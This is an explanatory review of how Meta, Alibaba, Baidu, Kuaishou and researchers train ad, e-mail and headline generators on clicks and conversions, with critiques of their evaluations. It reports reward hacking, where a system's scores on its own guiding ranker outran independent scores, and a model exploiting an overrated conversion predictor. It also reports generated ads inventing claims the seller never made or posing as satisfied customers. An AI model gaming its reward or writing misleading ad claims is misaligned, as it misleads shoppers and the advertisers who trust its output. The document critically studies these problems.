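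The extra variations might be a sign of better writing, since advertisers saw the suggestions before choosing them and kept more of AdLlama's. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that advertisers were more satisfied. But advertisers didn't know which texts would get clicks, so their choices show only that the texts appealed to them.

The audience may have changed too. Burtch and colleagues found that different versions of an ad often reach different kinds of people, a problem called divergent delivery, even in A/B tests that randomly assign users. In the AdLlama test, Meta assigned advertisers instead, so nothing ensured that the two groups' ads reached similar people. The same person could also see ads from both groups and click on an AdLlama ad instead of a competitor's, which would increase the measured difference even if total clicks on Facebook stayed the same.

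A direct test of the wording would have each model rewrite the same ad once, then show the two versions to similar audiences with placement fixed. Meta has not published such a test. AdLlama's text was probably still somewhat better at getting clicks, since Meta trained it to do that and choice alone seems too weak to explain the whole gain. The size of that improvement is unknown.

### Sales, accuracy and satisfaction

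The study did not report conversions. Conversions are rare, which is a good reason not to train on them but a weaker reason to leave them out of a comparison between two groups of more than 17,000 advertisers each. Meta has reported conversions for another tool. In April 2026, the trade news site PPC Land wrote that advertisers using Meta's video generator had a 3% higher conversion rate in a large test than those who did not. The article did not specify whether the rate was per click or per impression.

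Jiang and colleagues describe the increase in CTR as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. But return depends on how much advertisers spend and sell, and the study reports neither. If the extra people who clicked were less likely to buy than the others, as with the eye-catching products in Nguyen's shopping data, return would rise by less than clicks, or not at all.

Meta's reward also omits accuracy. It penalizes drift and length but, unlike Microsoft's 2021 reward, has no penalty for unsupported claims. The main safeguard is the advertiser, who must select a rewrite before it runs. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* (2025), a guide for software developers, makes advertisers responsible for checking the generated text and offers no warranty of its accuracy.

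The guide's example shows why checking matters. A model turns a seller's line, "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price", into four rewrites that include "unbeatable price", "best LED TV deals" and "high-quality options", none of which the seller had claimed. The guide doesn't identify the model, so the example is not evidence about AdLlama in particular. But a small seller might well accept such a line, and if it attracts clicks, RLPF would reward it.

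Meta inferred advertisers' satisfaction from the number of ad variations they made, and did not measure viewers' satisfaction. The study does not report how often people hid or complained about the ads, or whether those who clicked felt misled.

### One round of training, and other uses

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. AdLlama was trained in one round on a fixed set of past ads, so it could not try a new style and learn whether people clicked. They suggest repeating the process with results from AI-written ads. They also note that the reward does not account for creativity, the advertiser's instructions about tone, or the variety of ads across the platform, which affects users' experience. Because a text has no effect unless an advertiser picks it, they propose weighting each text's CTR by its chance of selection, which would train the model to appeal to the advertiser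 as well as the audience.

They argue that RLPF can work wherever an organization has a measure of performance. Their examples include marketing e-mails, product descriptions, customer-support agents trained on resolution rates and satisfaction scores, and lessons trained on students' test results. They also suggest public campaigns on vaccination or energy use, in which a model would rewrite messages to "better resonate" with their audience. This is much closer to persuasion in the broad sense. In a vaccination campaign, the model would learn to write messages that people open if it were trained on clicks, and messages that change what people do if it were trained on actual vaccinations.

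In all these cases, RLPF turns a general model into a specialized one. Nikulkov (2025), one of AdLlama's developers, also presents the method as a way to customize generic models for specific tasks in the conference talk *Improving Meta Generative Ad Text using Reinforcement Learning*. AdLlama began as a general-purpose chatbot model. Jiang and colleagues do not describe any transfer from the ad model or its click data to a general-purpose assistant.

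### Meta's later systems

Meta has since announced that Text Generation would move to Llama 3 and write headlines too, according to Swipe Insight's *Meta Unveils New AI-Powered Ad Creativity Tools for Advertisers*. Jon Loomer's *Tailor Text Variations to Personas* describes an option to write versions for different types of customer, which Meta derives from the advertiser's account and ads. Loomer also noticed, in *Up to 10 Primary Text Variations?*, that AI-written texts no longer seemed to count toward the limit of five, so one ad could have ten. The customer-specific versions and the extra texts both give the delivery system more to choose from.

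In June 2026 Meta announced tools that generate new ads from what has already worked for a business and then test them (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). One of the new features writes text directly onto images based on prior performance, CMOtech UK reported. This cycle of generating and testing ads resembles the repeated feedback that AdLlama lacked, but Meta did not say in the announcements whether it uses the results to retrain a model or only adds them to the model's instructions. By July 2026, more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads, including those for images and video, according to PPC Land.

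Meta researchers have published more detail about a system that uses past results without retraining the language model. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) start with a human-written text and ask an off-the-shelf language model for five alternatives. A small model trained on the advertiser's past A/B tests ranks them. The language model then receives the ranked list, writes a critique of what separates the best from the worst, and writes five more. The ranking model ranks all ten, and human reviewers check the best text from each of many such runs. The texts they approve enter a live test that gradually shifts traffic toward the best performers.

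One round of revision was enough. Lee and colleagues scored the texts with the ranking model that had guided the revisions and with a second one trained on separate data. After one round, the average score had risen by 0.32 on the first model and 0.36 on the second. After three rounds, the gains over the original texts were 0.28 and 0.16. Reward hacking therefore occurred even though the language model's parameters never changed.

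In the main live test, 5.1 million people received a promotional e-mail in one of 50 versions, 10 written by people and 40 by the system. People opened the best AI version 45.1% more often than the best human one. In two smaller tests, the best AI version led by 46.7% for phone notifications and 36.2% for another e-mail.

These gains are much larger than AdLlama's 6.7%, but they compare the best AI text with the best human text rather than the two groups' averages. There were also four times as many AI texts as human ones. If the two groups had been equally good, an AI text would have come first 80% of the time, and AI texts would have taken all of the top six places, as they did, about 24% of the time. Eight of the top ten were AI texts, which matches their share of all 50. The result strongly supports writing and testing many versions, but it is only weak evidence that the AI texts were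 better on average.

It is also unclear how much the ranking model contributed. The text it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, and the winning text was 19th in its ranking. Lee and colleagues emphasize that its top 30 included five of the six texts that beat the best human version, but a random ordering would do at least that well about 22% of the time. The ranking model had already helped choose which texts entered the test, which makes those texts harder to rank. Meta would have needed a group of AI texts written without the ranking model to measure its contribution, and the live tests had none.

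Response data can easily be used with any capable language model in this system because the data train only the small ranking model. The language model is instructed to write text that will perform better on the chosen measure of engagement. Its instructions do not mention accuracy, so human reviewers are responsible for catching false claims. Lee and colleagues did not report conversions because, they said, conversions arrive later and are too noisy for individual texts.

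## Two later ad-text systems that use live clicks and conversions

Meta trained AdLlama on a fixed set of past ads written by people, so the model never learned how readers responded to its own text. Alibaba, the Chinese company that runs the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall, addressed this gap by training a model on the clicks that machine-written product titles received. Baidu, which runs a Chinese search engine, went beyond clicks by rewarding a model for predicted sales as well as for the quality and variety of its text.

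### Alibaba's paired ads

Alibaba had already trained a smaller model on test results. For *CREATER* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2022), professional editors wrote two ads from the same customer review, both about one aspect of the product, such as taste. Alibaba then showed both ads to users. The researchers discarded pairs with too few impressions, an abnormally high click-through rate (CTR) or no statistically significant difference between the two ads. That left 43,985 pairs from 4,047 advertisers. Meta later used far more pairs, but the significance test in *CREATER* removed most of the doubtful labels.

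The model had 129 million parameters. It first practiced on 1.5 million reviews by filling in a missing segment of each, and then learned from the pairs through a contrastive loss, which is a penalty for failing to tell the winner from the loser. One version is

$$L = \max\big\{0,\; \gamma - \big(\log p(y^+) - \log p(y^-)\big)\big\}$$

where $y^+$ is the ad with the higher CTR, $y^-$ is the other ad and $p$ is the probability the model gives each. With $\gamma$ set to 1, the penalty disappears once the winner is about 2.7 times as probable as the loser. The model also learned to imitate both ads, including the loser, and the contrastive loss had a weight of only 0.001. Adding it raised the overlap with the editors' winning ads, on a common 100-point measure called BLEU, from 53.7 to 54.6.

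In a one-week live test with more than 12,000 advertisers and 10 million impressions, the model's ads had a 6.9% higher CTR than the advertisers' own texts and a 6.1% lower cost per click. Another model that used click data differently raised CTR by 4.5%. Every generated ad in the test came from a model trained on clicks, so the test doesn't separate the effect of training on clicks from the effect of basing ads on customer reviews.

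### Beating the seller's own title

Alibaba's newer system, CTOP, writes product titles for display ads. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, published in July 2025, defines its goal as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{CTR}(y) - \text{CTR}(y_{\text{human}})\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ is a generated title and $y_{\text{human}}$ is the existing title for the same item, written by the merchant or the platform. Beating a human title is a higher bar than the Bing and AdLlama tests set, since they compared one automatic system with another.

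The first attempt did not meet that standard. The researchers asked Qwen-2.5-7B, an openly available Alibaba language model, for several titles per item. They made its word choice more random to get variety, but the titles still resembled one another. As the number of titles per item grew, the share that beat the human title fell from 41.0% to 25.9%. A model trained on 50,000 preference pairs from this kind of test won only 42.1% of its comparisons with human titles.

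One remedy was to vary the titles by imitating different examples instead of relying on randomness. Alibaba collected titles that were written by experts or had a high CTR. GPT-4 wrote short instructions for each, such as "put the main benefit in brackets, then describe the item". For a new product, the system retrieved the titles of the five most similar products, and a model trained for the task imitated each one. About half of the resulting titles beat the human-written ones, regardless of how many the system wrote per item.

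### Weighing unreliable comparisons

Alibaba generated 1 million titles for 200,000 items and tested them for two weeks on 5% of the platform's traffic. Each of an item's titles had an equal chance of appearing, which limits divergent delivery. Each generated title that beat the item's human-written title became the preferred title in a pair with it. This produced 500,000 pairs for direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs without a separate reward model.

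Alibaba left out the comparisons that human titles won, so every pair has a machine-written winner and a human-written loser. A model can do well in training partly by avoiding whatever is typical of human titles, which may explain some of the later gain. The human titles were often strings of keywords, while the trained model's titles are shorter and tend to put a selling point first, as in "[IPX7 Waterproof] Electric Toothbrush".

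Many titles also won by luck, because most items had few views. At a CTR of 3%, an item with 100 views would get about three clicks across all its titles. In a trial with ordinary preference optimization, a model trained on items with at most 100 views picked the better title in 52.3% of test pairs, compared with 57.6% for a model trained on items with more than 500 views.

CTOP therefore weights each pair by the product of a gain and a confidence value. The gain is the winner's lead over the human title divided by the largest such lead for that item, times 2.5. Suppose the bookstore's own title for a novel has a CTR of 3.0% and two generated titles have 3.2% and 3.5%. Their leads are 0.2 and 0.5 percentage points, so their gains are 1.0 and 2.5. The best title for every item gets a gain of 2.5, even if its lead is tiny, so the gain separates strong winners from weak ones only within an item.

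The confidence value comes from a second group of users, who saw the same titles under identical settings. It is 1 if the title won in both groups and 0.5 if it won only in the first. Suppose each test identifies the better title 64% of the time, as for two close texts at Meta's minimum number of impressions. When the two tests agree, they are right

$$\frac{0.64^2}{0.64^2 + 0.36^2} \approx 76\%$$

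of the time. When they disagree by similar margins, the label is no better than a coin toss. Counting those pairs at half weight raises the weighted share of correct labels from 64% to about 68%. Dropping them would have raised it to 76%, at the cost of nearly half the pairs.

### Results on the shopping platform

Each version of the system then wrote one title for each of 1 million new items. Alibaba tested these titles against the human ones for two weeks, again on 5% of traffic.

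| Version | Share of titles that beat the human one | CTR compared with human titles |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating the closest exemplar | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Fine-tuned on each item's best winner | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| Preference pairs, equal weights | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| Preference pairs, confidence only | 58.5% | +3.79% |
| Preference pairs, gain and confidence | 60.2% | +4.76% |

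These comparisons are better evidence for click training than the Bing or AdLlama results because the versions share a base model, the last four learned from the same live test, and each wrote the same number of titles. Learning from pairs worked much better than imitating winners. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so small differences, such as the one between 3.48% and 3.79%, could be due to chance.

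Since late 2024, Alibaba has used the system on the platform's full traffic, where it raised CTR by 1.11% and ad revenue per thousand impressions by 1.02% compared with human titles. That is less than a quarter of the increase in the test. The researchers do not explain the difference, but a wider range of ad placements or fading novelty could have contributed. They also do not report whether shoppers bought more.

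### Baidu's reward for predicted sales

Baidu's system, described in *RELATE* (February 2026), writes search ads. It starts from Qwen3-8B, takes the user's query, the advertiser's keywords and information about the ad, and produces a title and description. Its training and test data came from 400,000 real search ads. Ideally, Baidu would solve

$$\max_{y}\; \text{CTCVR}(y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{quality}(y) \ge \tau_q,\;\; \text{diversity}(y) \ge \tau_d$$

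where CTCVR is the share of impressions that lead to a click and then a conversion, and $\tau_q$ and $\tau_d$ are minimum standards. Because hard limits are difficult to enforce in large-scale training, Baidu combined all three quantities into one reward. This turns the standards into trade-offs, since a text that falls short on quality can make up for it with a high enough predicted conversion rate.

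Baidu's reward is an estimated conversion rate rather than actual sales. A separate model makes the estimate from the query, the ad's details and the text. *Marrying Pricing and Advertising with LLMs* (Barro, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) also contrasts Alibaba's system, which learns from observed clicks, with Baidu's, which learns from predicted conversions. Prediction gets around the shortage of real conversions. *Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (2026) reports that this shortage made direct training unstable for an ad-selection model. Baidu's predictor estimates clicks and conversions jointly, so clicks, which are far more common, help it learn about both. The training depends on the predictor correctly ranking two texts for the same query, but Baidu did not report how often it does so.

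The quality part of the reward covers length, format, relevance to the advertiser's business, factual correctness, and risk control, which penalizes exaggerated or misleading claims. The diversity part subtracts points for phrases of 2 to 10 words that appear too often across the generated ads. Baidu added it because readers tire of repeated text and reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few high-scoring templates.

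### Which words get the credit

Because the predictor scores a text immediately, training doesn't have to wait for real conversions. But most of the reward still arrives only after the last word is written, so the training algorithm has to determine which words contributed to it.

Baidu used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several texts for the same input, here five, and compares each text's reward with the group's average. Baidu's version adds a penalty for particular words:

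$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_5)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_5)} + \alpha\, r^{\text{token}}_{i,t}$$

$A_{i,t}$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of word $t$ in text $i$. The first term is the same for every word in the text and includes the rewards that make sense only for a whole text, such as predicted conversions, relevance and correctness. The second term is negative for words on a blacklist or in an overused phrase, and zero for all others. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term.

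Suppose five versions of the bookstore's ad score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so every word of the best version gets about +1.4. If that version contains a blacklisted phrase with a penalty of 2, the words in the phrase get −0.6. Training then makes the phrase less likely and the rest of the ad more likely. If the whole text had a single score, the penalty would count against the other words too.

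This method can locate the words that broke a rule but not the words that would help sell the product. If an offer of free returns accounts for the whole predicted gain, the model still gives "the" and "and" as much credit as the offer, and it learns the difference only over many texts.

### What the constraints cost

Baidu added the rewards one at a time and measured each version after 150 training steps. Semantic quality in the table combines relevance, correctness and risk control.

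| Rewards in use | Predicted conversions per impression | Semantic quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 | 0.478 |
| Conversions added | 0.450% | 0.658 | 0.211 |
| Diversity added | 0.320% | 0.621 | 0.894 |
| Semantic quality added | 0.184% | 0.935 | 0.923 |
| Same rewards, with word-level penalties | 0.203% | 0.939 | 0.965 |

The conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions, but the text became less accurate, less relevant or riskier, and much more repetitive. The full system kept only about a quarter of the predicted gain. Microsoft's phrase penalty had a similar drawback. However, the diversity reward accounts for part of the loss at Baidu. The constrained versions also improved more slowly and were still improving when Baidu measured them, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

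It is unclear how much of the lost gain would have been real sales. Baidu did not show the unconstrained ads to users, and it is hard to believe that wording alone could triple conversions. The model had probably found texts that the predictor scored too highly. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem with their ranking model's top choice at Meta.

In live traffic, the full system produced 9.19% more conversions per impression than an older production model trained on ads with a high CTR. The system's predecessor, a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to imitate ads that drew many clicks, had already gained 5.25% over that older model. If the two figures are comparable, the new system improved on its predecessor by about 3.7% ($1.0919/1.0525 - 1$). Baidu calls the 9.19% gain statistically significant but does not give the number of impressions, the length of the test or a confidence interval.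 In a blind comparison of 300 pairs, human judges preferred the new system's ad in 49% of cases and its predecessor's in 9%, and called the rest equal.

### Persuading people or finding buyers

Wording can change what people buy as well as what they click. Barro and colleagues cite an experiment in which a lender mailed loan offers to more than 50,000 former clients and randomly varied the letters. Showing one example loan instead of four increased demand as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by 2 percentage points. Because the letters varied at random, the difference in demand measures persuasion, meaning a change in what people do.

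Rewarding conversions is closer to that kind of persuasion than rewarding clicks, because clicks made out of idle curiosity are not rewarded. Baidu's training also prevents the model from choosing an easy audience, because it compares five texts for the same query, and a query from people who are eager to buy helps all five equally.

People who already intend to buy can still influence the reward, because the predictor learned from past ads and advertisers did not choose their wording at random. If well-known brands write "official store" more often, and people who search for those brands already intend to buy, the predictor may attribute their purchases to the phrase. Baidu's model would then learn to use the phrase for other advertisers. The predictor also takes the ad's details as input, which may correct some of this error.

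The other problem is that the measure counts only conversions that follow a click on the ad. Suppose 10,000 people search for a novel, and 20 of them would buy it from the bookstore anyway through an ordinary search result. One ad draws clicks from 15 of these 20 and persuades 5 more people to buy, so it gets credit for 20 sales. Another draws clicks from 5 of the 20 and persuades 10 more, so it gets credit for 15. The first ad scores higher, although the second sold twice as many extra books. Randomly assigning people to the two ads wouldn't change the result. Burtch and colleagues make the same point about Meta's A/B tests, which compare credited outcomes and so don't establish which version has the larger effect relative to showing no ad.

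Companies can correct for this. Li and colleagues used lift tests to adjust TikTok's daily counts of new users credited to advertising. After TikTok moved its budget in response, the share of credited users who would have joined anyway fell by about 15 percentage points. Neither Alibaba nor Baidu applied such a correction to its training data.

It is also uncertain how much a conversion reward adds, because training on clicks can increase sales too. In *AgenticGen*, Bu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a system built by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to plan video ads, including their scripts and captions. They trained it mainly on CTR, using groups of 12 videos for the same product that TikTok showed at random. Compared with a version trained only by imitation, it raised CTR by 2.72% and conversions per click by 2.63%. If the extra clicks had come from people with no interest in buying, conversions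 per click would have fallen. But the reward also included a judgment of quality, which may have contributed to the gains, and the conversions were again those credited to the ads.

On this evidence, Alibaba's system learns to persuade people to click, and its randomized tests isolate that effect fairly well. Baidu's system aims for conversions, which are more consequential than clicks, but its reward doesn't distinguish people the ad persuaded from people who would have bought anyway.

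### Quality checks and false claims

The quality checks mostly look for forbidden wording and obvious errors. At Alibaba in 2022, a filter removed ads with banned words, and people checked the rest for false, useless or harmful content. Between 90% and 95% passed. Wei and colleagues nevertheless concede that their ads were not always faithful to the reviews. In one of their examples, a customer had written that some fruit was fresh, sweet and well priced, but the model's ad promised "a big portion", which was not in the review. They present this ad as more appealing than those of competing models.

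CTOP's instructions forbid inventing prices, promotions, shipping terms or endorsements, but the training does not penalize such inventions. The researchers did not count how many titles were false. One title they present as a success begins "Finally Found an Efficient Heated Knee Wrap!", which reads like a satisfied customer's comment but may not come from a real customer.

Baidu's checks go further because its reward also covers correctness and misleading claims. The company's automated compliance system, which screens for breaches of advertising rules, passed 94.0% of the new model's ads, up from 82.7% for its predecessor and 73.0% for the older model. Baidu says the correctness reward penalizes factual errors and violations of common knowledge, but neither that reward nor the compliance system necessarily reveals whether a clinic has the success rate it advertises. Unlike Microsoft, Baidu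 did not report how many ads human judges found inaccurate.

An ad can also pass these checks and still mislead. For a search on correcting nearsightedness, the predecessor's ad recommended an unnamed method that parents could try at home for 15 minutes a day. The new ad drops that claim but appeals to parents' worry by telling them to seize a "critical window". It also suggests more than it offers. It says that childhood nearsightedness does not mean a lifetime of wearing glasses, but the treatments it lists are better eye habits and optical correction, which usually means glasses or contact lenses. It says only that these treatments slow the condition.

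Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, decided against reinforcement learning because the risk of false content was too high. In *PushGen*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried several training methods, including direct preference optimization and GRPO, for phone notifications that advertise videos. Clicks depended heavily on details such as a celebrity's name or a specific number, so training on clicks can teach a model to add such details even when they are not in the video. Bie and colleagues considered these errors unacceptable but give no error rates.

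They instead fine-tuned a model on past notifications and used a click-trained reward model only to choose among its drafts. Each past notification needed a CTR above 0.6%, with fewer than 40% of the resulting video views being very short and fewer than 1% drawing a negative reaction. These limits screen out notifications that attracted clicks but disappointed viewers. CTR rose 14.1% for the notifications that the system replaced, so Kuaishou got a large increase in clicks without training the writing model to maximize them. The reward model still favors drafts that attract clicks, but because it only chooses among finished drafts, it cannot teach the writing model to invent a celebrity.

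## Headlines, marketing e-mails and search ads in published field experiments

The ad systems above learned from companies' own click records, which outsiders generally cannot examine. Headlines are easier to study because Upworthy, an American news site founded in 2012, released its test results. For each story, Upworthy's editors wrote several "packages", usually a headline with an image, and the site showed them to visitors at random. The Upworthy Research Archive covers 32,487 of these A/B tests, from January 2013 to April 2015. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports that the tests had 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks, an average CTR of 1.52%. Upworthy's owner and a team of academics announced the archive in November 2019 (Ottaviani, Nickl and colleagues, 2021, *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading*).

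One test compared three headlines for an article about gas drilling in New York:

| Headline | CTR | Clicks | Impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply | 0.56% | 15 | 2,675 |
| How YOU Can Help New York Stay Un-Fracked In Under 5 Minutes | 0.72% | 19 | 2,639 |
| Why Yoko Ono Is The Only Thing Standing Between New York And Catastrophic Gas Fracking | 1.24% | 34 | 2,734 |

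The Yoko Ono headline got more than twice as many clicks as the plainest one. Its lead over the runner-up, 34 clicks to 19, just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The headline also makes the boldest claim, and the archive doesn't record whether readers who clicked thought the article lived up to it.

Each version in a test had the same chance of appearing, so the archive should not suffer from the divergent delivery that complicates Facebook's ad tests. But the random assignment was faulty for part of the period. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) excludes tests created from June 25, 2013 to January 10, 2014, following a correction that the archive's creators published in 2024. Ye and colleagues' data include those months.

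### A prediction as a head start

An ordinary A/B test shows some readers weak headlines, and a news story may be stale before the test ends. Ye and colleagues first checked whether a language model could pick the winner without a test, and in 2024 it could not do so reliably. GPT-4 found the best headline in at most 40% of tests, compared with 33% for their random-guessing benchmark. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the results of about 12,000 tests, was right 47% of the time. People did no better than chance, even when choosing between only two headlines whose click-through rates differed significantly.

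LOLA, short for LLM-Assisted Online Learning Algorithm, therefore uses the fine-tuned model's prediction only as a starting point, which live clicks gradually override. It treats the prediction as if 1,000 people had already seen the headline. For each headline it calculates two optimistic estimates of the CTR:

$$U_1 = \frac{c}{n} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n}}, \qquad U_2 = \frac{c + 1000\,\mu}{n + 1000} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n+1000}}$$

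Here $c$ and $n$ are the headline's clicks and impressions so far, $\mu$ is the model's predicted CTR, $t$ is the number of impressions in the whole test so far, and $\alpha$ is 0.08. The square-root terms add a margin for uncertainty, which gives headlines with little data a chance to appear. LOLA takes the lower of the two estimates for each headline and shows the next visitor the headline with the highest result.

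Suppose the model predicts a CTR of 2% for a headline. After 2,000 impressions across the whole test, the headline has had 500 impressions and 5 clicks. The live data alone give 1.00% plus a margin of 0.99 points, or 1.99%. Including the prediction gives 1.67% plus a margin of 0.57 points, or 2.24%. LOLA uses the lower figure, 1.99%, so the overly high prediction no longer helps the headline.

Ye and colleagues compared LOLA with three alternatives: an ordinary A/B test that uses the first 20% of traffic for testing, an adaptive test that shifts traffic toward promising headlines but doesn't use the model's predictions, and the model's predictions with no test. The table shows how many more clicks LOLA got than each alternative.

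| Impressions per headline | Ordinary A/B test | Adaptive test | Prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +8.7% | +7.0% | +0.1% |
| 400 | +5.8% | +4.0% | +3.0% |
| 1,000 | +5.1% | +2.2% | +5.0% |

With very little traffic, nearly all of LOLA's advantage came from the prediction. At 1,000 impressions per headline, adaptive testing by itself beat the ordinary test by 2.8%, and the prediction added another 2.2%.

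These results come from simulations that generated clicks from recorded click-through rates. Ye and colleagues did not run LOLA on a live site. Upworthy's real tests gave each version about 3,600 impressions, so the model would probably have contributed less at the site's actual traffic. LOLA chooses among headlines that people have already written. Ye and colleagues suggest adding headlines written by a language model, but they did not try it.

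### Marketing e-mails and search ads

Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra (2024) fine-tuned language models on the results of A/B tests of e-mail subject lines, and the models then wrote subject lines with a higher click-through rate than human-written ones, as Loghmani (2025) reports in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*.

Training seems to matter, because a model that hasn't been trained on clicks can do worse than people. ZenML, a software company, describes a service that used ChatGPT to write subject lines for its e-mails. In the first A/B tests, these got 56% as many clicks as subject lines written by the service's users. Alibaba's model had the same problem with product titles before it was trained on clicks.

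Random assignment also matters, because without it outside factors can affect both the text and the clicks. Loghmani considers publishers that can't run experiments and might train on records of how their headlines did over time. If a bookstore mentions gifts mostly in December, when people are shopping anyway, a model trained on its records will learn to associate the word "gift" with clicks, even if the word has no effect. Loghmani proposes correcting for these outside factors during fine-tuning.

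In other cases the benefit is mainly lower cost. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu of the University of Chicago ran three experiments on the daily marketing e-mails of an online wine retailer, Wine Access. In one, they compared e-mails written by people with e-mails from a model trained on five years of the company's most successful e-mails. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?*, the two kinds performed about the same, but the AI's e-mails cost far less, and AI had the highest projected annual profit in all three experiments. The model only imitated past successes, an approach that had worked less well for Alibaba than learning from pairs.

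*Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising* (Reisenbichler, Reutterer and Schweidel, 2026) tested search ads written by a language model with human involvement. The model was guided by keywords from the advertiser's landing page and from the pages that rank highest in ordinary search results. In field experiments with a software company and a business school, these ads got more impressions, clicks and conversions than ads from human writers, GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. The gains are not evidence about training on clicks, because the guidance came from keywords rather than a record of which ads people clicked.

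Search advertisers usually pay for each click, and Reisenbichler and colleagues found that more heavily optimized text could raise the price. If the bookstore has $100 to spend, an increase from $1.00 to $1.25 a click reduces the visits it can buy from 100 to 80. Alibaba's 2022 system, however, lowered advertisers' cost per click by 6.1%. Reisenbichler and colleagues also warn that results may get worse when AI has optimized both the ad and the landing page.

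### Asking a model or training it

Commercial models have improved a great deal since Ye and colleagues tested GPT-4. In November 2026 Jung and An, of the company Sigmine, used the Upworthy archive to compare language models asked which headline people would choose with models trained on the choices people made. From each test they took the two headlines with the most clearly different click-through rates, as long as the difference was statistically significant and the image and lead paragraph were the same. The trained models learned from tests created before October 2014. All the models then had to pick the winner in 2,892 later pairs.

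| Method | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which got the higher CTR | 72.1% |
| Simple classifier trained on clicks | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on clicks, best two versions | 86.5% and 87.4% |

Qwen3 is a family of open models from Alibaba, used here in sizes of 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Opus 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, is far more capable in general than either, yet the smallest click-trained model beat it by 11 points. Letting Opus reason at length and taking the majority of five answers raised its accuracy only from 70.2% to 73.7% on a subset of 600 pairs. Sonnet 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, improved from 62.8% to 71.2% on the full set when each question came with ten similar pairs and their results. The public archive may also have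 been in the commercial models' training data, which could only have raised their accuracy.

Training on clicks takes little computing power at this scale. One of the two best versions trained in 43 minutes on a single Apple computer. The amount of data mattered more, since the same version reached only 77.8% when trained on a quarter of the tests.

The other version learned from click counts through the formula

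$$\text{CTR}_{ij} = \sigma\big(\alpha_i + \ell(h_{ij})\big)$$

where $h_{ij}$ is headline $j$ for article $i$, $\ell$ is the score the model gives the headline, $\alpha_i$ is the appeal of the article and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. All headlines for one article share the same $\alpha_i$, so a popular subject cannot raise the score of its headlines. If two headlines have click-through rates of 1.20% and 0.27%, their scores should differ by about 1.5. The 43-minute version instead saw the competing headlines together and learned to match each one's share of the clicks. Jung and An had planned in advance to test whether counts would do better than shares. The difference was 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.0, so the test did not show an advantage.

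The 87% accuracy isn't directly comparable with the 57% of Meta's reward model, because the tasks were different. Jung and An tested only on pairs with a clear winner, whereas many of Meta's labels were probably wrong by chance. Upworthy's editors also wrote headlines that differed a lot from one another. Even among the clear pairs, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 87% in the third with the widest gaps to 80% in the third with the narrowest. A publisher that wants the best headline still has to run the test, because the two best 8-billion-parameter versions picked the top headline in a whole test only 46% and 47% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

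### Other audiences

It is still unknown whether a model trained on Upworthy's readers can predict other people's choices. Jung and An removed a test of transfer between platforms from the paper and plan to release its results later. They did test transfer over time, and a version trained only on tests from before June 25, 2013 lost about 4 points on headlines from 2015. With a simpler classifier, most of the equivalent loss came from having less training data rather than older data. But all of these readers came to one English-language site, mostly from social media, within about two years.

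Jung and An did train separate models on other audiences, and the advantage of training varied:

- On news clicks from Microsoft's MSN site, the model had to pick the article a particular reader had clicked. Once it knew what that reader had clicked before, a trained model was right 38.1% of the time and Sonnet 38.6%, compared with about 22% for guessing.
- For likes on a Chinese short-video platform, the trained model classified 78% of 200 new videos correctly as popular or unpopular, from their titles and descriptions of their frames. Sonnet managed 58%.
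- For watch time on Kuaishou, where the model had to say which of two videos a person had watched for longer than about 18 seconds or to the end, training on captions gave 56%, not far above chance.

Only the Upworthy data came entirely from randomized tests. The MSN data and similar records depend partly on what each platform chose to recommend, so a model trained on them may have learned the platform's recommendation patterns as well as the audience's preferences.

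These results suggest that training for each audience works better than building a single model of what makes text clickable. They also suggest that a general-purpose model may predict a person's clicks quite well from that person's history, without training on click records.

### Which wording won

Jung and An also measured how headline features correlated with winning. In the table, a positive correlation means that the headline with the feature tended to win, or that the model tended to choose it. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 would mean that the feature perfectly predicted the winner, or the model's choice, in every pair.

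| Feature | Actual clicks | Qwen3-8B, asked | Opus 5.5, asked | Qwen3-8B after click training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark | −0.17 | +0.08 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| More words | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.17 | +0.16 |
| A digit | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| "I", "me" or "my" | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.11 |
| "You" or "your" | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The untrained Qwen model more often chose headlines containing a question, although readers tended to avoid them. Opus correctly predicted that questions would put readers off but underestimated the effect. After training, Qwen's choices closely matched the readers'.

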